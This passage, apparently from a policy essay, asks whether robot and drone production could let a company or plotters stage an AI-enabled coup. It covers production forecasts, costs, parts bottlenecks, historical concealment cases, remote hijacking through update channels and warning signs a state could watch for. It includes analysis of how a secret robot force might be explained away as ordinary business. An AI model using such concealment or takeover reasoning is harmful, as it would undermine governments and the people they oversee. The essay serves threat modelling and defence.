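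Researchers have begun to collect better data. A group at MIT under Pulkit Agrawal built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the wearer feels some of the forces through the joints. The work won a best-paper award at a robotics workshop in May 2025. Brooks considers it an improvement on video, but still far from capturing what a human hand feels.

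### How long the gap might last

Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He also calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over human manual work generally within decades. A coup regime might be able to automate some warehouses once the first profitable humanoids arrive, but it would still need nurses, electricians and jailers until humanoids were much closer to doing manual work generally.

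Others expect much faster progress. Scientific American reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were "a few-years-away problem". Nvidia sells the chips that many robot makers would need, so he also has a commercial interest in the forecast. The magazine observes that most humanoids are still learning in simulators or with people operating them remotely. A remotely operated robot still needs a human worker, although that person can do the job from another room.

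Brooks warns people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because it might fall on them. Even if coup plotters didn't care about injuring bystanders, a fallen robot could block a corridor, and somebody would have to pick it up. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years' time, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. A state that watched only for machines shaped like soldiers could therefore be looking for the wrong machines.

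Brooks's timetable reflects the pace of human researchers, who would need to understand dexterity better, then spend years producing solid laboratory demonstrations and more years building products that customers can use. Forethought's scenarios begin with AI systems that do the work of millions of researchers, and Brooks does not consider how such systems might change his timetable. They could probably shorten the first stage and test many designs in simulation. But they would still have to find out whether a real finger wears out after a month, which a simulator can predict only if its designers already understand the wear. If AI made such tests much more informative, ten years could shrink to two, but nobody has shown that it can do this.

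A company might also avoid part of the problem by changing the world to suit its robots. Brooks describes this happening in parcel delivery, where soft packaging and suction cups developed together until machines could easily grab the packages. A company that built its own factories, warehouses and power stations could design them so that simple grippers were enough. If it seized a whole country, it would still inherit old hospitals, flats and water mains. It would leave fewer such places for human workers to run if it took the slow route to power and spent years rebuilding much of the economy before anyone challenged it.

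## How many robots could be built, and how fast

Davidson guessed that 10,000 drones might seize a capital. On generous assumptions, a force of about 298,000 ground robots could police a hostile country of 50 million. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, including civilian ones, or 10,000 every five and a half hours. Humanoid robots are much rarer. At the rate makers shipped them in 2026, worldwide production of 298,000 would take almost six years.

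### Who makes robots now

Most industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor, so they could not seize a government building, but they can help build machines that could. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, and more than 600,000 new installations during the year (*Press Releases*, 2026).

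China installed 295,000 factory robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, and had just over 2 million in use, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Chinese makers outsold foreign ones there for the first time that year. Japan installed 44,500 in 2024 and South Korea 30,600, according to The Robot Report (2025). American factories installed 38,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), and IFR estimates that China installed about ten times as many.

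Chinese companies dominate humanoids even more. The consultancy Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025, including 5,168 by AgiBot, 4,200 by Unitree and 1,000 by UBTECH, as reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The American companies Figure, Agility and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

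Output has since grown quickly. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH made three-quarters of those shipped in the third quarter. These counts are rough. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two world totals, 19,100 and 22,000, as well as a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000.

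Few of these machines do work that a new regime would need. More than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or collecting training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total.

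Four-legged robots are more common and already work in security and surveillance. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers produced 81,000 in 2025, about 40 per cent of them from Unitree, with the cheapest models costing around $1,600. They also estimate that makers produce more than 2 million first-person-view drones (small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera) a year. The war in Ukraine drove the growth in drone production, much of it in artisan workshops. Global production capacity would not be much of an obstacle for a plotter who needed only drones.

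### Promises and deliveries

American humanoid makers have repeatedly delivered far fewer robots than they promised. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, but a year later he claimed only several hundred, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). If that means at most 500, Tesla reached no more than 5 per cent of its target. Agility's stated goal for its factory, which Denain and Rivière use as a model for their estimates, is 10,000 robots a year, but the factory makes between 150 and 500.

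Tesla's production of Optimus robots rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, according to a report relayed by Lambert (2026) in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Most of those robots stayed inside the company for testing and training, and the ones in its factories did specific programmed tasks under supervision. In October Tesla announced that it had started production on its high-volume line but gave no unit count, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

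Musk now wants Tesla to build 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That would be just over a million a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that he also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits how many robots the line can finish. Tesla considers the hand the hardest piece of hardware.

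AgiBot's claims are more credible. The company said it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Omdia's figure for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 19,500 shipped, which is close enough to make the claim believable. UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for its industrial model to 5,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

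### What an hour of robot work might cost

The cost of robots matters because cheap robots would sell in huge numbers, and the sales would pay for factories that nobody could otherwise justify building. This is true even though a plotter might not care whether a robot was cheaper than a soldier.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated the cost of running a humanoid robot that could do human physical work, though he accepted that no robot yet could. He assumed that the robot would cost $100,000 and work around the clock for three years. Maintenance would cost a third of the purchase price each year, the robot would draw 0.3 kilowatts, and running its AI might cost as much as $10 an hour. Together, these costs come to about $18 an hour.

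Todd then estimated how far mass production could lower the price. Each doubling of solar panel output cut costs by about 20 per cent. If robots followed the same pattern, ten doublings, from 10,000 robots a year to about 10 million, would bring the price down to roughly $10,000. A humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, so he thought the price could eventually reach $1,000, but he doubled that to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stayed hard to make. He expected the cost of running the AI to fall to about a third of its level each year. The table applies his assumptions to each robot price, and the last two columns assume six years of falling AI costs.

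| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $3.81 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance | $3.77 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| AI | $10.00 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | about $18 | $0.80 | $0.20 |

More than half of the first total is software, so it could fall a long way even if hardware prices stayed the same. Hardware prices are falling too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Unitree cut the pre-tax price of its G1 humanoid from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months, and has heard of deals well under $20,000. World shipments roughly quadrupled over a similar period. Under Todd's rule, that growth would lower the price by 36 per cent, and Unitree's price fell by at least 45 per cent. But buyers see little use for Unitree's humanoids beyond entertainment and research, so the G1 is weak evidence about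 the price of a robot that could replace a worker.

Todd's hourly figures also assume that a robot works as fast as a person. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) finds that robots are typically three to ten times slower. At those speeds, the work a person does in an hour would cost $54 to $180 with today's robot and $2.40 to $8 with the $10,000 one. Only the $10,000 robot would then undercut wages in rich countries.

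Breakdowns raise the cost further. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many factories want equipment to work 99.99 per cent of the time, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Agility has achieved that in specific applications, but not with a robot doing many kinds of work. The newsletter General Robots estimates that a robot costs $26,000 a year, including repairs and supervision. That is about $3 an hour if the robot never stops, or $13 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year.

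Other forecasters expect costs to fall at very different speeds. The investment bank William Blair thinks operating costs could drop below $10 an hour by the early 2030s (*The Sub-10-Dollar Hourly Wage*). RethinkX expects them to fall below $1 an hour before 2035 (*How much will robots cost in the future?*).

No company can buy 298,000 humanoids today that can do a soldier's work, and this would be a bigger obstacle to a private force than money, even at today's prices. That many robots would cost about $30 billion at $100,000 each, or about $8 billion at the G1's price. By comparison, Tesla expects to spend about $20 billion on capital investment in 2026.

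### The arithmetic of doubling

If output doubles at a steady pace, then after *t* years a maker that starts at *N₀* machines a year will be making

*N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)*

machines a year, where *d* is the doubling time in years. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so 20,000 a year is a realistic starting point for the largest maker. Reaching 1,000,000 a year means growing fifty times over, which takes 5.6 doublings. The table gives the time this takes at different rates. Its last column adds up all the machines built along the way, since a plotter could keep those as well.

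| Doubling time | Where makers have achieved it | Years from 20,000 to 1,000,000 a year | Machines built meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 2.8 | 0.7 million |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 4.7 | 1.2 million |
| 12 months | Illustration | 5.6 | 1.4 million |
| 33 months | Drones of all kinds, 2022–2025 | 15.5 | 3.9 million |

A maker that kept every robot it built would have the 298,000 in the policing example long before its output reached a million a year. Building that many would take 3.5 years if output doubled every year, and 2.2 years if it doubled every six months. A company that sold nine out of ten would take much longer, unless it could still control the ones it had sold.

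We can also use the formula to check a company's promises. If "several hundred a week" in August 2026 meant 400, Tesla was making about 20,800 robots a year. To reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, it would have to double output about every 2.8 months for 16 months, twice as fast as the humanoid industry has grown.

Denain and Rivière warn against expecting even the industry's six-month doubling to last. The growth began from a few hundred machines, and going from hundreds to thousands is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and demand from laboratories and showrooms is limited. Denain and Rivière consider the ten-month doubling of four-legged robots a more reliable guide.

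### Robots that build robots

The calculation above treats the doubling time as fixed. In their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar forecast that it would shrink in three stages. First, AI systems would direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot-run factories would make more robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year with today's physical technology. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

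If a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, output grows by much less than double, because nobody is free to run the extra machines. In the second stage, robots are the workforce, so their owner can double workers and machines together, which doubles output. The new output can then pay for another doubling. Today's economy does not grow this way because new workers take about twenty years to grow up and train.

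Estimates of the speed differ considerably. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a growth model in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, doubling every 2.6 years. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate that physical output would double roughly every year if robots did all the labour. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about the calculation, presents that as the result even under heavy regulation.

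These calculations assume that robots can do almost everything in the economy. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that economists remain sceptical and that financial markets don't seem to have priced in faster growth. It argues that most objections are doubts about whether such robots are possible, and that explosive growth would follow if they were. But a few tasks that robots could not do, or were not legally allowed to do, might prevent the loop from starting.

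Small changes in the doubling time add up quickly. If output doubles every year, it takes 5.6 years to grow from 20,000 robots to a million. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, because robots are helping to build the factories, it takes 3.6 years. If each later doubling instead takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, because parts are running short, it takes 9 years.

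The loop would help a plotter least at the beginning. Denain and Rivière leave it out of their forecast because it matters only after companies have put large numbers of capable robots to work. A company taking the slow route to power that Forethought describes could reach that point, but a small group with a secret factory probably could not.

### Parts, power and permits

Each joint of a humanoid needs an actuator, which combines a motor with a reducer, a precision gear that trades the motor's speed for force. Actuators and joints make up more than half the cost of building the robot, according to William Blair. Reducers are the tightest limit on production that Denain and Rivière found. Their model humanoid needs six planetary reducers, the type used in joints such as thighs, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. That would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if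 nobody else bought any.

World humanoid output of about 50,000 a year would reach that ceiling in 1.7 years if it doubled every six months. Dexterous hands would cause the shortage sooner. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. A plotter who used simple grippers would avoid this, but the robots could do less.

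Reducers are hard to make, though easier than computer chips, and suppliers are expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, they think output could plausibly rise 10 to 30 times. If that happened at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Their forecast assumes human managers, so production might be higher with very capable AI.

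Electric motors use rare-earth magnets, and *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limited supplies from China among the unsolved problems of the Optimus programme. The Chinese government could therefore hold up production at an American company trying to arm itself with humanoids. A Chinese company would have its suppliers nearby, often in the same industrial cluster. Chinese companies shipped more than 97 per cent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

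Batteries are unlikely to limit robot production. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of battery capacity a year, and a million robots with a generous 10 kilowatt-hours each would use half of one per cent of that. Cameras and ordinary sensors are even more plentiful. For drones, Denain and Rivière expect a shortage of propellers first, and possibly of chips, but they still think production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030.

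Running the robots would take little electricity. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts each, a million humanoids working at once would draw 300 megawatts, less than one large nuclear reactor produces. The factories that made the robots and their parts would need more.

Buildings take longer. A new plant can go up in six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in the West, where converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. Conversion is probably faster partly because the site already has a grid connection and many of the permits. By Denain and Rivière's figures, making a million humanoids a year would require about 11 million square feet of factory, roughly two plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 4,000 people would have to build the plants, and another 4,000 to 12,000 would work in them until robots could replace them. That is far more people than took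 part in any of the successful coups described earlier.

### What car makers did in the Second World War

Todd's most ambitious claim is that converted car plants could be making a billion robots a year within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that capacity carried over to robots weighing 80 kilograms, the plants could make about 840 million robots a year. A later article by 80,000 Hours gives a range of 100 million to a billion.

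Weight is a crude measure of what a factory can do. A reader who replied to Todd on Substack objected that the flow of parts usually limits a factory more than its floor space does, and that a robot's joints must be made much more precisely than a car's. He expected the change to take 20 years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that superintelligent AI could bring production to a billion robots a year in about one year. Neither had much evidence, but car makers have switched to making complicated military machines before, and there are records of how they did.

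In the United States, that switch was fast by peacetime standards but still took years. Chrysler broke ground on a tank factory near Detroit in September 1940 and completed its first tank the following April. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, finished its first complete bomber there in the autumn of 1942, and did not approach its planned rate of one an hour until 1944. American carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942, which released workers and machine tools for military orders. The Chrysler and Ford plants were new, so part of what people remember as conversion was car companies using their skills at new sites.

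Denain and Rivière compare how fast output grew before and after several such shocks. The last column below shows how long it would take to go from 20,000 machines a year to a million at the faster rate.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Years from 20,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 2.6 |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 3.8 |
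| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 6.0 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7 times | 7.4 |

The wartime governments in the first three rows could ration materials, place orders of any size and tell whole industries what to make. A private company plotting a coup would have none of that authority, and would have to bid for parts against customers with lawful uses for them. A president allied with the company could lend it some of that authority, for example by giving its orders priority in the name of defence. Without such help, the company would probably do worse than the American tank makers, unless its AI compensated for the disadvantage.

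Tesla's Fremont plant is a current civilian example. The company built its last Model S and Model X there in early May 2026, removed the old production lines in 46 days, and announced the first production-quality robots in October. If Musk meets his target, the plant will reach full output about 20 months after the last car was built and, as at Willow Run, long after the first machine.

A robot maker that switched to military production might have to change much less than Ford did when it learned to build a bomber. A humanoid robot that carries boxes could carry a rifle with little change to the production line.

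## Whether preparation could pass as ordinary business

A company that made warehouse robots would have a lawful explanation for almost everything it needed to equip a private army, including a factory, motors, batteries and a test yard. Its ordinary business would serve as civilian cover for building a force. The cover is plausible because robots are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same production line could make robots that guard a warehouse and robots that guard a captured ministry, with the two differing mainly in their software and orders.

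The think tank RethinkX, which expects robots to take over most labour, takes this argument furthest in *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026). It argues that new software could move a country's robot workers to security duties in an afternoon, but concedes that combat would also require weapons, tougher hardware and secure command. The robots would need the skills too. In the RUSI commentary *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026), Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus's defence business, cites a Stanford finding that AI robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks.

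Urbanski expects the machines that fight to be four-legged robots, aircraft and boats, while other military robots scout, clear mines and carry supplies. But he thinks they may all use the same actuators, batteries and sensors as civilian machines. If so, an investigator who found such parts in a factory would learn little about what the finished machines were for. According to RethinkX, several armies have also armed commercial robot dogs from makers such as Unitree, which says it did not authorise this.

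### Hiding a thing and hiding what it is for

A plotter might hide a store of armed drones, or might keep thousands of robots in full view and hide only the plan to use them against the government. A search could uncover the drones, which would be strong evidence of a crime. Searching the robot warehouse would reveal much less, because inspectors would find what the company had said was there. They would need evidence of intent, such as an order, a weapon design or a witness. The plotters in Forethought's fast scenario depend on hidden weapons, while those in its slow scenario need to hide only their purpose, and perhaps not even that until late in the process.

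Nobody has yet tried to build a robot army behind a civilian business, so the best evidence comes from states and groups that prepared other kinds of force under cover: Germany in the 1920s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and Ukraine's security service before June 2025.

### Germany after the First World War

The peace treaty of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and forbade the country to make aircraft, tanks, submarines or chemical weapons. Allied inspectors sent to check compliance soon had trouble classifying dual-use goods. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, quote a British general on the inspection staff who wondered whether a field kitchen or a motor lorry counted as war material. Factories were harder to classify. Nitrogen compounds went into both fertiliser and gunpowder, and another general reported that the machinery for making sporting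 rifles and military rifles was "practically the same".

The German army hid some weapons and organisations at home and moved much of its forbidden work to Soviet Russia. Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* describes 255 agreements that Soviet negotiators worked on with German firms over twelve years, to modernise factories, make weapons and run farms. Chemists went to Russia to experiment with poison gas under cover of a society for agricultural products. In 1925 the army leased an airbase there, and hundreds of pilots, mechanics and observers arrived over the next three years.

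Many people knew something about Germany's secret rearmament. Nearly every major German industrial company received Soviet contracts. The head of the army, Hans von Seeckt, wrote that the government must not officially know about his dealings with Moscow, but Burns and Urquidi cite research showing that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s had at least a general idea of them. Most of these people probably kept quiet because they also disliked the Treaty of Versailles, or made a living from breaking it. A company planning a coup could not count on that kind of loyalty from its engineers.

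The inspectors' military commission had only 337 officers and about 700 other ranks for all of Germany, yet it made almost 800 visits in six weeks in the autumn of 1924. It found factories that had not been converted to civilian work, surplus arms, and a general staff operating under another name. A newspaper report of the time, *German Armaments*, credits surprise visits with most of the main discoveries. In June 1925 a New Zealand newspaper, the Auckland Star, reported in *Arms in Germany* (1925) that the commission had accused Germany of secretly keeping weapons.

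Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that no important evasion escaped the inspectors between 1923 and 1927. They admit, when discussing earlier years, that people who break treaties may not leave records. Germany's early dealings with the Soviet Union are also a large exception to the inspectors' success, because the Allies did not know about them and they became public only in 1926.

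The Allies failed to stop Germany mainly because they disagreed about what the evidence meant. The commission could not punish anyone and had to ask the Allied governments to act. Britain's prime minister, Lloyd George, thought in 1920 that the German government was sincerely trying to disarm as fast as it could. His French counterpart, Millerand, thought it was cheating. Both men accepted that Germany was behind schedule, but they could not tell why from the reports. Britain later grew impatient to end the inspections, and the last commission left in January 1927, before Germany had fully complied. Its report on hidden arms remained secret until a Belgian senator had parts of it published in 1933, according to *Germany's Obligations*.

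The German army deceived foreign governments, and its own state largely protected it. A company preparing a coup would have to deceive its own country's police, who can search buildings and question staff without causing a diplomatic dispute. A president allied with the company could take away that advantage. Investigators would then, much like the Allied inspectors, see a good deal but depend on someone else to act on it.

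Burns and Urquidi think Germany's secret work before 1933 added little to its military strength. Johnson gives more weight to the pilots trained and the aircraft designs tested in that period. Both views can be right, because the secret programme preserved skills that Germany used when it later rearmed openly. Similarly, a company might need to hide only its weapon designs, and do most of its manufacturing as an ordinary robot maker.

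### Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas

Japanese police had clearer evidence than the Allied inspectors but still acted too late. On 20 March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. The cult had a sarin plant at its compound in Yamanashi Prefecture, west of Tokyo.

Everybody could see Aum's compound, so the cult had to hide the work inside. Its cover was its status as a religion and the shell companies that bought the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police at First Overlooked Obvious Clues* (2001). The cult had 12,000 members at its peak, but a small circle around its leader made the weapons.

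Even so, many outsiders noticed that something was wrong. Just after the attack, The Independent reported that pungent fumes from one of Aum's properties in Tokyo had put several neighbours in hospital, and that the cult had said it was burning perfume. *Why a notorious Japanese doomsday cult tried to buy a $400,000 laser* describes how staff at an American manufacturer asked what the cult wanted the laser for and got answers that raised more questions. Parents' groups and people who had fled the cult also complained.

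In June 1994 Aum used sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The local police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a machinery salesman who lived beside the spot where the attackers had parked and had been the first to call for help, The Japan Times (2014) recounts. By August other officers knew that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, according to *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a book by Takashi Kakimi, who then headed the national police agency's criminal bureau. The table combines dates from the review with those in The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) and an account by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ).

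| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late September 1994 | The national police agency hears that fumes have killed plants near the compound |
| 7 October | The agency orders soil samples |
| 16 November | Its laboratory reports sarin residue in the soil |
| 25 November | The criminal bureau drafts a plan to search Aum's premises with 600 investigators |
| 15 December | Senior officials meet for an hour and decide that a search would be premature |
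| 1 January 1995 | The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reports the residue on its front page |
| 24 February | The bureau decides to search in early March with about 3,000 investigators |
| 17 March | The police effectively settle on 22 March |
| 20 March | Aum attacks the subway |

The attack came 124 days after the laboratory result. The police delayed a raid partly out of caution, since raiding a nerve gas plant could kill officers and would require protective clothing from the defence agency. Jurisdiction was another obstacle. Only three prefectural forces had cases against Aum, and Tokyo's much larger force had none until cult members abducted a man in the capital at the end of February. Kakimi told The Asahi Shimbun that the police also lacked enough evidence to make arrests in the two kidnapping cases they meant to use as grounds for a search. He told The Japan Times (2025)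 that the police did not regard Aum as dangerous when he took over the bureau in September 1993.

Aum apparently chose the date of its attack because it expected a police raid and wanted a diversion. Six of its followers served in Tokyo's police, so one of them may have warned it. The obstacles to raiding the cult proved manageable after the attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that 2,500 officers entered its compounds within days, and that police had more than 300 members in custody by early May, some on charges as minor as failing to return a library book.

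A robot company preparing a coup would be harder to catch than Aum in one respect, because its product has an ordinary commercial use. Sarin has none, so the police could tell from soil samples what Aum's plant was making. Finding robots in a robot factory would give them no such evidence, and a government that hesitated for four months over nerve gas might hesitate longer over robots. But the company's task would be harder than Aum's. Aum needed only enough gas for a single attack, whereas coup plotters would have to win over or hold off the army and then govern.

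Aum Shinrikyo also shows how hard it can be to make weapons secretly, even for a cult that reportedly had more than $1 billion in assets. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses interviews with insiders to study the cult's chemical and biological programmes and their difficulties. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the biological programme a failure. Very capable AI might solve some of the scientific problems that defeated Aum, but its users would still need real-world tests.

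### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, in an operation Ukraine called Spiderweb, its security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from lorries inside Russia. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of those. President Zelensky said the preparation took a little over eighteen months.

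The Ukrainians hid the drones inside what looked like ordinary freight vehicles. Russian media reported that the drivers did not know what they were carrying. Zelensky said every drone had its own operator, which means well over a hundred people took part, but they served a state at war and had good reason to keep silent. If Russian security services saw any warning signs, they did not understand them in time. A few lorries are easy to miss among the freight on a large country's roads, especially when nobody is looking for them.

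Ukraine's drone operation is the best evidence among the three cases that small armed machines can get close to important targets unnoticed, but it is much weaker evidence about a coup. The operation ended once the drones had damaged parked aircraft, whereas drones in a coup would have to stay in the capital while soldiers decided which side to join. Davidson's guess of 10,000 drones is also about 85 times the number Ukraine used. And the operation had the resources of a national intelligence service and the support of its own government.

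### What automation would remove

Much of what the authorities learned about Aum came from former members, neighbours and salespeople. A company with automated factories would have fewer insiders, but it would still have neighbours and suppliers. The table shows how full automation might affect the main traces a secret force would leave. It describes a future factory, since today's robot factories employ thousands of people.

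| Trace | Effect of automation | How a robot maker could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who talk | Few remain on the line; installers and repairers may remain longer | It has automated production, as its investors wanted |
| Payrolls and recruitment | Much smaller | The same |
| Barracks, meals and drill | Replaced by storage and charging halls | Stock awaiting delivery |
| Materials and parts | Still there | Growing sales |
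| Electricity and heat | Still there, apart from lighting and heating for workers | Normal industrial use |
| Shipping | Still there | Deliveries to customers |
| Testing | Simulation replaces some of it | Ordinary product trials, unless the machines carry weapons |

Suppliers would probably remain useful witnesses for longer than anyone else. Suppose a company sells 100,000 humanoids a year, each with six of the precision gears described earlier, so that its sales explain the purchase of 600,000 gears. If it also secretly built the 298,000 robots in the policing example in the same year, it would need about 2.4 million gears, four times as many as its sales explain and about 80 per cent of current world production. Other robot makers would run short of gears and complain long before anyone suspected a coup.

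Comparing purchases with sales works less well for a small force. If the company kept 10,000 extra robots, it would need 10 per cent more gears than its sales required, but waste and spare parts might explain a difference of that size. Investigators would then have to count the robots. Small drones are even harder to detect because they are so light. At two kilograms each, 10,000 would weigh 20 tonnes, an ordinary amount for a factory to ship in a day.

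Idle robots would also be expensive. Even at $15,000 each, the 298,000 robots would tie up about $4.5 billion without earning anything. A company with outside shareholders would have to account for that money, though a private owner would face fewer questions.

Weapons are harder to explain than robots. A warehouse business has no obvious need for explosives or ammunition, and many countries license their sale. Weapons also need testing, which takes space and makes noise. Engineers can do part of the testing in simulation, but a company would not know whether its armed robots worked until it had fired real weapons from them. A defence contractor could explain both the ammunition and the firing range, so investigators would have to check whether the quantities matched its orders.

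These traces help investigators find machines that a company is hiding, but they are of little use if the company puts its robots to work. Robots working in the owner's own warehouses and power stations would earn money, and they would account for the parts he had bought and the electricity he used. Investigators would need to examine the software to see whom the robots obeyed and what they could be told to do. Even a careful audit might find nothing if the owner had not yet given an unlawful order, although it could establish that nobody else was able to stop such an order.

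### Robots that belong to someone else

A company might be able to use robots it has made but doesn't own. Makers of connected machines send them new software to fix faults and add features, and someone who controls that channel could in principle change what the machines do. RethinkX lists hijacking among the dangers of a large robot workforce, along with governments seizing robots from their owners. The risk would come from insiders as well as hackers, because the maker needs lawful access to do repairs.

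Remote control of other people's machines already exists in a limited form. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops who had taken farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol could not start it because it had been locked remotely. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a Chinese electric bus and found that its maker could reach the battery and power controls over the mobile network and could in theory stop the bus. Ruter did not find that the maker had misused this access.

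Stopping a machine is much easier than giving it a new job. A delivery robot told to guard a road would still be unarmed and might not have the skills, and its owner would notice it was missing within hours. Many owners could switch their machines off or shut them in. Scattered robots would have to travel before they could act together. A hijacked fleet is therefore a poor substitute for a purpose-built force today. It would become a better one if customers bought large numbers of capable general-purpose robots, especially if security firms and police forces bought armed ones.

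Regulators have gone furthest with cars. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against selling new passenger cars whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with the 2030 model year. United Nations vehicle regulations, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024, require carmakers to get approval for their systems for managing cybersecurity and software updates.

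Robots have received less attention. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. In December the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new foreign-made drone models for sale in the United States.

The American measures target foreign suppliers, so they would do nothing about an American company that misused its own robots. The UN regulations also cover domestic makers, but they are designed to keep out hackers and prevent faulty updates. They leave the maker in charge of the update channel, which is the access a plotter inside the company would want.

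## Which signs a state could watch for

A sign is an indicator only if it is more likely when someone is preparing a coup than when no one is. Many honest companies keep unsold robots in a warehouse and control the software of those they have sold, so neither fact would justify an investigation. A large robot factory is a very weak indicator, since almost everyone who builds one wants to sell robots. A much better indicator is a factory owner's failure to account for a third of the robots produced.

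In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson said he didn't have "an amazing answer" about what to watch for. He suggested tracking how far the leading AI companies are ahead of everyone else, how much government and military work AI has taken over, and who can see how companies and officials use the most dangerous capabilities. Those measures would show whether an AI-enabled coup was becoming possible, but catching a particular plotter requires more specific signs. The table lists twelve, with rough guesses at their timing.

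| Group | Sign | Who could see it | Innocent explanation | When it would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
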